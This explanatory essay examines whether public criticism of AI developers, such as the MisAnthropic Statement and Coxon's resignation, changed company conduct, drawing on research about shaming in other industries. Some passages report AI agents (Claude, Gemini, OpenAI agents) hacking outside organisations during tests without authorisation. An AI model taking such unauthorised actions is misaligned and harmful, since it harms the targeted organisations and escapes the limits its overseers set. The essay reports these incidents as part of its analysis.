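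Paying for Claude makes a customer complicit too, but only slightly. If that were enough to disqualify critics, few people who understand these systems would be free to criticise them. People who bear the risk and have no part in the industry have the clearest standing. Standing matters less when a critic is reporting facts, because the public needs to know that a company skipped its tests even if the person who reveals it is a hypocrite.

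### Accuracy, proportion and a chance to reply

In 2020 the philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr argued that public shaming can be a legitimate way to uphold a valuable social norm. They said it should be proportionate and necessary, should not be abusive or invade people's privacy, and should leave the target a way to regain good standing.

Criticism is hard to keep proportionate when thousands of people join in. Each may post one harsh sentence that would be reasonable by itself, but together they may ruin someone's life. Shaming can then become a collectively produced harm too. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can survive shaming that might ruin a named engineer.

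A critic who wants a company to change its conduct should say what change would be enough. The MisAnthropic Statement is weaker on this point, because its signatories list no steps that would satisfy them. Exame notes that they made no concrete request of investors. Nate Soares's separate essay is better in this respect, because Anthropic could do some of what he asks.

Critics should also ask a company for its side before publishing, especially if the charge concerns its motives or events that outsiders did not see. Asking matters less when the evidence is a published policy. The statement came out a day before the shares began trading. This helped investors, who could still decide not to buy, but it gave Anthropic little time to answer, and companies tend to be cautious about what they say during a share sale.

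*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) provides some evidence on how ordinary people assign blame, from three studies with 1,153 participants. In one study, 406 people read about a woman with symptoms of a heart attack whom a hospital's AI system had classed as non-critical. After eight hours, she either received medicine or died. The participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the hospital deserved.

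People tended to blame both the developer and the hospital, and did not excuse one because the other was at fault. They blamed the developer more if the system had downgraded the patient because she was a woman, and this affected their blame of the developer more than whether she died. Her death had a larger effect on how much they blamed the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may judge each party by what it controlled, since the developer designs the system and the hospital decides whether to use it.

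The participants judged a developer and its customer, so the results may not apply to rival developers. If they do, the public could blame Anthropic for its own conduct without excusing OpenAI. The patient's death affected the participants' judgments even though the system made the same decision whether she lived or died, which suggests that public blame, like legal liability, depends partly on luck.

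A critic who moves from the company to one of its employees has to ask the five questions again about that person, and the answers will usually be more favorable to a new engineer than to Amodei. Publishing the engineer's name or protesting at her home would violate Billingham and Parr's limits on privacy and abuse, even if the charge against her employer were true.

### Whether employees should speak out

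Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company's public assurances are true. Bagiński and Buteau address people who joined AI companies to make the technology safer but think the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or in people losing power to machines. They argue that anyone who holds that view and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence should say so publicly. An employee can do this without resigning or insulting her employer, for example by saying that her company will cooperate if enough others do and will otherwise try to win.

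Bagiński and Buteau argue that worried employees should speak out. If they stay quiet, nobody can see how widely their worry is shared. Working at such a company may also gradually corrupt a person's judgment, and Bagiński and Buteau think silence makes this almost certain. Silence also lets people who joined for money or status pass as secretly worried. Bagiński and Buteau say employees with influence should press their company to let staff speak without retaliation, and should say so publicly if it refuses. They want people concerned about AI to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't.

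The argument about shared knowledge is persuasive. When more than a thousand employees signed the July letter on pacing, each could see that many colleagues agreed. The call for suspicion is less convincing, because people have innocent reasons for silence. An employee's visa may depend on her job, or she may be pressing her concerns inside the company and think going public would lose her influence there. A duty to speak should be strongest for people who know a great deal and can bear the consequences.

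A senior researcher can criticize their own company while still working there, as Hubinger did. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Hubinger supported him publicly and wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Axios reports.

Companies have not always made it safe for staff to speak candidly. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised after the press reported this. Anthropic admitted the same year that some of its severance agreements had also contained clauses against criticism. It now promises that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. It also promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and in March it published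 details of wider channels for reporting them.

Rules like these don't remove the fear. When OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits became public in 2025, Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying this did not seem great.

Organisations outside the companies may be afraid too. According to Exame, Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but did not dare to sign. Nobody can check this while the groups remain anonymous, and as the campaign's organiser, Hendrycks benefits if its support looks broader than the list of signatories. Because such fear is plausible, a missing signature is weak evidence that an organisation disagrees, but it isn't evidence that the organisation secretly agrees.

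## What studies of other industries show about publicly naming companies

Public criticism may change nothing, even when it is fair. Researchers have studied for decades how factories, polluters, famous brands and governments behave after someone names them publicly. Most of this work concerns conduct that one organisation controls and outsiders can check, and little of it covers harms that competitors produce together.

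### How criticism could change a company

Customers may leave a company that has been publicly named, since a hospital or bank that buys AI models has some reason to avoid a disgraced supplier. But this does little to slow a race between developers, because most customers who left Anthropic would go to OpenAI or Google, which are racing too.

Investors may sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips. Staff may resign or press for changes from inside, and recruits may turn down job offers. Because AI researchers are scarce, unhappy staff could hurt a frontier developer more than they would hurt most firms. Politicians and regulators may open an inquiry, pass a law or keep their distance from an unpopular company.

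Rivals of a named company may improve their own conduct because they fear being named next, or they may enjoy its trouble and change nothing. The people who run a company usually want to think well of themselves, so a criticism they recognise as true may influence them even if no customer or investor cares, though one they consider unjust may only make them angry.

### Safety violations in the local newspaper

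The best evidence comes from workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety law but can inspect less than one per cent of workplaces in a year. In 2009 it began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. About one inspection in a hundred led to fines that large.

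*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so managers could not aim to stay just below it. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each factory in the same sector.

OSHA often failed to follow its own rule of issuing a press release when a fine exceeded a cutoff, so Johnson's 2017 draft adjusts for this in estimating the effect on workplaces within 5 kilometres over the next three years. Factories fined just above the cutoff were 26 percentage points more likely to get a press release, and inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at their neighbours. If the press releases caused the whole drop, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45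 / 0.26), a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 at neighbours of factories fined just below the cutoff. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also fell, though that estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres. The number therefore depends heavily on what one counts, but the effect of a press release is large either way. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%.

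This design separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine, since factories on both sides of the cutoff paid nearly the same amount. Johnson also repeated the test with made-up cutoffs and found no effect. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance from the publicized factory, so the publicity apparently influenced only workplaces in the same sector.

The improvement also appeared only where trade unions were strong. Johnson thinks managers feared that their own workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Neighbouring workplaces did not improve more on the violations described in the press release than on others, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that press releases merely taught managers what inspectors were looking for. Business customers may also have mattered. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy gives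 the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA named it.

AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they are hard to replace, which may give them similar leverage over their employers. A more important difference is that OSHA named a factory only after an inspector had found it breaking a written rule, and the owner could usually comply without anyone else's help. No inspector has established how much competition from Anthropic speeds up OpenAI's work, and neither company can solve that problem alone.

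### Poor ratings and good ones

Ratings are a milder form of publicity. KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' social and environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid the worst offenders. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies, using KLD's expansion of its environmental ratings to many firms it had not rated before. Firms that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. They improved most where improvement was cheap, or where heavy regulation of their industry gave them more to gain from it.

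The firms added in KLD's expansion had not asked to be rated, which helps show that the ratings themselves had an effect. But dirty firms have the easiest improvements left to make, so some might have caught up without being rated. This evidence is weaker than Johnson's, where the comparison is fairer because the fines were nearly identical.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that manufacturers KLD had not rated also cut their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries, where managers may have expected to be rated soon. In both studies, ratings had the most effect in heavily regulated industries, and the press releases Johnson studied also came from a regulator. Frontier AI has far fewer binding rules, so public criticism of developers has less government authority behind it.

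Praise can have the opposite effect. Researchers who studied KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, found that firms with favourable ratings performed worse afterwards (*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). A company might relax once it has a good rating, or worry that shareholders will think it is spending too much on social responsibility. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades for AI developers resemble KLD's ratings, and these findings suggest that a low grade is more likely than a high one to encourage improvement.

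### Protests, share prices and good works

King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, tested whether protesters, who usually have no power to fine or inspect companies, can still affect investors. They looked at protests against American public companies that The New York Times covered between 1962 and 1990, and compared each company's share price with what investors would have expected given the wider market. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the price fell by between 0.4% and 1% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and longer stories led to larger falls.

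BYU News reports that the researchers found no greater damage from large protests and boycotts, although they had expected it. A handful of people who got a long newspaper story could harm the share price as much as a crowd. Investors reacted more to labour and consumer issues than to other causes. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage were less vulnerable, probably because investors had other information to go on.

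A fall of 0.4% to 1% would erase $4 billion to $10 billion from the value of a trillion-dollar company. But Anthropic and OpenAI already get so much coverage that their investors would probably learn little from one more protest. The study measured only what investors did over a few days, so it cannot show that any company changed its behaviour or that its share price stayed down.

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined how companies responded to 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. It counted the companies' *prosocial claims*, which are statements that advertise good deeds or good values. Companies made more of these claims after a boycott, especially if it had attracted a lot of press attention or if they had a good reputation to protect. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports that highly reputable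 firms raised their charitable giving by up to 30%.

This helps the charities, but not necessarily the people on whose behalf the activists called the boycott. A clothing brand accused of using child labour can sponsor a hospital without inspecting its factories. Similarly, a developer accused of racing could announce a large grant for safety research and keep its release schedule. Critics can guard against this by asking for a specific change and checking whether it happened. A company may also respond by saying less. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell argued that firms may do this when they fear charges of hypocrisy.

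King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies with a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. They suggest that misconduct is more noticeable in such companies, and that activists choose them because their fame draws attention to the cause. Anthropic's position as the main target of 2026 is therefore fairly ordinary, and only weak evidence that it behaves worse than its rivals.

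Boycotts also affect how politicians treat a company. *Blacklisted Benefactors*, by McDonnell and Timothy Werner, found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of a company's campaign contributions, and the company received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and fewer government contracts. For critics who object to a developer's lobbying, this may matter more than a brief dip in its share price. It would also have a downside for them if the company was lobbying for a law they wanted.

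### The chemical industry's shared reputation

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that had never operated in India. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call such a reputation a *commons*, meaning a resource that everyone in the industry uses and any one of them can spoil. (The King here is Andrew King, while Brayden King worked on the studies of protests and boycotts.)

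One study used share prices to measure how much an accident at one American chemical company harmed the others. This spillover grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after 1989, when the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of conduct on health, safety and the environment that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, a specialist on such codes, finds that trade associations impose them mainly in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently dangerous, and points to public distrust as the motive in the chemical industry.

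The finding gives competitors a selfish reason to care about one another's conduct. If an xAI model caused a disaster, customers and legislators would probably not blame xAI alone, and Google might lose business or face new restrictions. Criticism of a single developer could therefore prompt the others to agree on common standards. But a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing its share of the work, a problem that Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls free riding.

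Responsible Care began without outside inspections or real penalties for members that ignored it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies over about a decade. They found no evidence that joining made a company improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what would be expected of firms of their size and type. Using plant-level data, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members.

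So the industry's reputation with investors recovered after the programme, but the programme's members did no better than outsiders at reducing pollution. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a company could become less prone to accidents without cutting its routine emissions. But they should worry anyone who hopes that criticism will lead AI companies to regulate themselves, because a voluntary code may satisfy the public before it changes what the companies do.

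*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* followed chemical companies for ten years and found that they seemed to take part in self-regulation to keep up an institution that benefited the whole industry, rather than to gain advantages reserved for members. This suggests that some companies will accept a burden for the good of their industry, though not necessarily a large one.

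Responsible Care also changed after the criticism. By 2002 its managers had added a security programme with compulsory third-party checks (Duke Chronicle, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King writes that a government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He adds that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

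### Backlash

The largest body of research on shaming concerns governments. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, compared publicity about human rights abuses with what happened next in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. After the publicity, governments reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. One reason was that some abuses are easier to stop than others. A more troubling reason was that some governments offset improvements with repression, for example by holding an election and then terrorising the opposition.

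Critics of companies should expect the same kind of substitution. A developer criticized for late safety reports might publish them on time by testing less, and a critic who checks only the publication date would count this as a success.

Other studies have found that criticism helps. *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after human rights criticism. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes research on more than 400 activities by human rights organisations, in which criticism worked better when other groups also pressed the government. Snyder (2019) considers the overall evidence mixed. He thinks people often respond to shaming by outsiders with anger and defiance because they feel the critics look down on them.

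The effect of public criticism depends heavily on who makes it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments take criticism more seriously when it comes from allies, whose aid and friendship they could lose. They dismiss an enemy's criticism as hostility, and can use it to rally support at home. In Public Seminar, she recalls that US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after a dissident. People in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" as an address for the American embassy in Beijing, and the exchange did not improve human rights in either country.

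Employees can leave a company much more easily than citizens can emigrate, so a company's leaders have more to fear than a government's from trying to rally their people against outsiders. But employees who believe their company protects the world may well see an attack on it as an attack on the cause. Terman's work suggests that Anthropic's staff would listen more to Shaya Zarkesh, a former colleague who praises much of what they do, than to a White House official who calls their fears a hoax. This is only an analogy, since nobody in this literature studied AI companies.

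### Harms that competitors produce together

A factory that fixes its guardrails makes its workers safer whatever other factories do. But if OpenAI delays a model by six weeks, much of the benefit depends on whether Google and Anthropic use those weeks to get ahead. Johnson's study and the research on ratings therefore provide little evidence about whether shaming a company can slow a race. They measured violations and emissions at individual sites, and nobody has done a comparable measurement of how much one competitor causes another to rush.

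These findings carry over better to a developer's separate acts, such as publishing a safety report late or misleading users about a model's test results. A company controls such acts and outsiders can verify them, as researchers did when they re-tested face-recognition systems after a critical audit. Johnson's results give some reason to hope that rivals would take notice too, because the largest effects he found were at workplaces that the newspaper had not named. But those workplaces improved their compliance with rules that already applied to them. If there is no rule about how fast to build AI, a rival that reads criticism of Anthropic's speed may not know what to do differently.

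Sweatshops, which Iris Marion Young used to illustrate shared responsibility, come somewhat closer to a joint harm. In a 2010 paper, Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s campaigns against Nike and other brands. They found that unskilled workers' wages rose considerably more at the factories that campaigners had targeted. The campaigns did not cause significant further job losses, although profits fell and some smaller exporters closed. The brands could afford to pay more, and they were famous enough to fear bad publicity. The minimum wage also roughly doubled in the same period, partly because of US government pressure, so the targeted factories' competitors also faced higher costs.

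The most encouraging case is soy from the Amazon. In April 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation that traced soy from newly cleared rainforest through Cargill, an American grain trader, to the chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. McDonald's and other buyers then put pressure on the traders as a group, which addressed an objection Cargill could have raised, that another trader would buy any soy it refused. That July, the companies that bought about 90% of the region's soy agreed to stop buying soy grown on land cleared from then on. Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in 2015 that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon were on recently deforested land in the two years before the pact, compared with about 1% by 2014. Other policies against deforestation also contributed to the decline.

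Here campaigners named two companies and got an agreement that bound most of the industry, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Farmers had plenty of pasture that was already clear, so the traders could go on buying soy without losing much business. Satellites could show which farms had cut down forest, so a trader that bought from them risked exposure. AI developers would give up far more by slowing down, and satellites can't detect shortened safety tests, though independent evaluators working inside the companies might.

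In August 2025, officials at Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the traders as a suspected cartel and ordered them to suspend their agreement. An agreement among AI developers might also be challenged under competition law.

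## What public criticism has changed at AI companies

Several AI companies have changed their conduct after public criticism since 2018. In most of these cases, critics had caught one company doing something that outsiders could check. In the autumn of 2026, bigger announcements followed criticism of the AI race itself, but it is much harder to tell whether the criticism caused them.

### The face-recognition audit

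In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese developer of Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, but sent them the results before publishing.

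Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group, similar to the named companies' rates before the criticism.

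The comparison is incomplete because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they too may have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies may also have already been developing better versions. But three companies made large improvements within months on the specific problem they had been criticised for, so the audit probably caused much of the improvement. Each company could also fix the problem on its own by training its software on more varied faces. IBM went about this badly. In 2019 it released a collection of about a million faces taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the knowledge of many of the people pictured.

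Amazon disputed the second audit's methods. In June 2020 it stopped selling face recognition to the police for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. IBM and Microsoft announced restrictions in the same week. The audits had given campaigners their evidence, but the companies probably acted when they did mainly because of the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

### Exit agreements, safety reports and old promises

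OpenAI made the quickest reversal. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that the company required departing staff to promise silence if they wanted to keep their shares. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Within a week, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares and was releasing most of them from the promise.

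OpenAI created the agreements itself, and ending them did not help any competitor. It had other reasons to drop them, because they were legally risky and unpopular with its staff, but those reasons had existed for years before the article appeared. The article may also have led Anthropic to announce that July that it was removing similar clauses.

Google's late safety report is a weaker case. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, after journalists noticed that it was missing, so the British parliamentarians who complained that August cannot have prompted it. Google has been more punctual since, publishing safety documents for Deep Think on 1 August and Gemini 3 Pro in November on the day each model was released. The Deep Think document came out before the parliamentarians' letter, so the earlier press coverage is a more likely cause of the change. The European Union's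 rules for general-purpose AI, which took effect on 2 August, may have mattered more than either the letter or the coverage.

Journalists also got information out of Google. In September 2026, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, the company disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The inquiry is the most obvious explanation for the timing, since the break-ins were four months old, but Google might have disclosed them anyway because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already admitted to similar incidents that summer.

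Precise and accurate criticism does not always change what a company does. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth danger level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had just released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having defined the fourth-level safeguards. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it had defined which abilities would trigger the fourth level. It had still not published the detailed warning tests it had promised and did not say that it would.

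### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has tried to apply this kind of pressure by having a panel of independent experts grade the leading developers' safety practices twice a year. The table gives the overall grades of the five American companies in all four editions.

| | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
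| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

All five companies improved their grades between the first and second editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but only Google DeepMind and Meta have moved up since. The grades are not fully comparable across editions because the questions and the panel have changed. The latest edition (2026) also added two measures of harm, covering military use and how companies handle serious incidents. Small changes in score can also alter a grade. For example, OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that earns a C+.

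More companies now answer the index's questions, which is the clearest sign that they care about it. Five did so for the December 2025 edition, and Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. As of the previous edition, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblower policy, which it did after the row over its exit agreements.

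Five companies again answered the survey in July 2026, but this time Meta answered and xAI did not, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell, partly because answering the survey is one of the 37 things the panel grades, so a company can raise its grade slightly just by responding.

Meta also made a more substantial change by publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several other companies did the same as American and European legal deadlines approached, and the Future of Life Institute itself connects the new frameworks with those deadlines. Companies have moved the wrong way on their most expensive promise, which was to pause alone if their models became too dangerous. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned it. The panel told Anthropic and Google to restore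 their promises, and neither has. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

The French developer Mistral, which ranked last, said the index did not suit its way of making models. A bad grade is harder to ignore for a company that advertises its safety than for one that rejects the standard.

### What companies were doing before September 2026

AI companies had started to slow down before either Jacob Coxon's resignation or the MisAnthropic Statement. Anthropic announced its most expensive safety measures on 30 November 2026, less than three months after the resignation and twelve days after the statement, but this timing alone doesn't show that the critics caused them.

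According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that the company would help build the systems this would require. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should make the rules. No company promised to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that the companies' offers that summer depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms everyone could verify.

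Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training without waiting for other developers, mainly because of the July break-ins. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer to announce such a pause, after OpenAI.

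Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally worked on pretraining switched to safeguards, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic disclosed all of this about a week before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused the changes, though the July letter from more than a thousand AI employees may have contributed to them.

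OpenAI's leaders were moving in the same direction. On 6 September, two days before the resignation, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until developers had shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

### Four days in September

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes his essay as nearly 4,000 words long, with a three-step plan involving rival companies and foreign governments. Amodei could have written it in four days, but he had probably been working on the ideas for longer. When Altman endorsed the essay, he said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (Hindustan Times, *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*).

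The resignation may well have affected the timing, and perhaps also the one new commitment Anthropic made on its own, to admit outside evaluators. A company whose own researchers warn the public about its work has a strong reason to let outsiders examine it. The Associated Press offered a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic and OpenAI saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders shortly before they hoped to sell shares. Both could be true, and his criticism had an effect in either case.

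But the companies did not give Coxon the pause in development he had asked for. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been calling out the whole industry rather than Anthropic. Coxon had in fact named both Anthropic and OpenAI. A chief executive can accept a charge of racing on behalf of the industry and give up very little, but nobody could have answered the face-recognition audit that way.

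Later in September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, and abandoned the release of its next flagship model after the model did worse on safety tests. It took both steps in response to problems it had found in its own systems. Musk, by contrast, answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right".

### The draft bill

Specific criticism seems to have had more effect on Anthropic's lobbying that autumn. After critics objected to its leaked draft bill, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws, and said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and making sure developers can shut down their models, as thezvi reported at the time. Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling"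 and that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas.

The critics had asked for almost exactly this, so they probably had some influence. But Anthropic might have changed its position anyway if it expected a less friendly Congress. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to change and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Nobody can yet say how much the change matters, because Amodei's essay is only an outline and Anthropic has not published the revised text.

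Nathan Calvin's list of complaints includes a smaller example. Anthropic had written to Congress that Claude's hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a badly configured test, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. The company later retreated from that claim, according to Calvin's account, which thezvi reproduces.

### The statement and the share sale

On 18 November, the day the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, Anthropic and its banks priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range they had given investors. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. At $78 a share, Anthropic would have raised nearly $5 billion less.

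The statement did not visibly put investors off, but the price is a poor test of its effect. Large buyers place their orders over days or weeks, so most had decided how much they would pay before they could have read the statement. King and Soule found that protests lowered share prices by 0.4% to 1%, which here would be between 33 and 83 cents. A difference that small would not be noticeable in a price that ended up $9 above the middle of the range. Their method also requires a share price from before the protest, and Anthropic's shares had no public price before 19 November.

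Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 on 30 November, WPXI reported, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the training delay.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and introduced a 14-day wait before using them in research, which it called experimental. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the launch delays costly. He said no security incident had prompted the training delay.

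Anthropic has not said when it decided on any of these steps. Based on the dates, it could have decided to delay training either before or after the statement. Pretraining that was due to start in late November could start six weeks later, in early January, so Anthropic could have changed its plans after 18 November, but it would have had to act fast. The company says it is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up new computing systems that protect its models from theft, and large projects of that kind usually take more than a few days to plan. It had also moved staff similarly in August.

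Because of the share sale, the date of the announcement may show only when Anthropic felt free to make it. Anthropic probably paused releases late, since it released two models on 9 November, unless it does not count those as frontier models. It could have adopted the 14-day wait very quickly, because waiting requires no new equipment.

The measures do not closely match the statement's charges either. Anthropic did not restore its promise to pause, and Amodei repeated that a general pause was neither feasible nor desirable. The delay's stated purposes were to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, neither of which the statement mentioned.

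The 14-day wait is a better match, because it is meant as a first step towards a limit on self-improvement. But METR's report of 5 November had already given Anthropic a reason to act. Anthropic had also been considering such rules for some time. Weeks before the statement, when Cimino defended the draft bill, he said the company was still working out whether Amodei's ideas on pacing could become law. Amodei presented the November measures as evidence that Anthropic believed in the legislation it was proposing.

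Regulators may also have influenced the company. In June, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners for about two and a half weeks, which gave the company a reason to show officials it can restrain itself. In September, Anthropic and its main rivals also committed to stronger internal controls under a White House accord, though the commitment was voluntary.

The July incidents and the prospect of regulation probably did most to slow Anthropic down, while employees' warnings probably brought some of its announcements forward. The statement of 18 November may have influenced how Anthropic presented its measures, but there is no direct evidence that it caused any of them.

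### What rivals did in November

Eight days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki disclosed how well the company's models had predicted text in pretraining. Developers normally keep these results secret. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought establishing shared safety measures was more urgent.

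The measure works as follows. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of N tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

Lower scores are better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a model that scores 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor their models better.

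Rivals could use such a limit to check on one another, but the measure has serious flaws. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. The measure also leaves out everything a company does to a model after pretraining, so a company could keep to the limit and still race to make its models more capable. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable.

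Mustafa Suleyman, who runs a competitor, Microsoft AI, supported the proposal and said that his company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on the same test, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, but none of these proposals is binding yet. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the two men cited the competitive disadvantage caused by their September pause as a reason for common standards.

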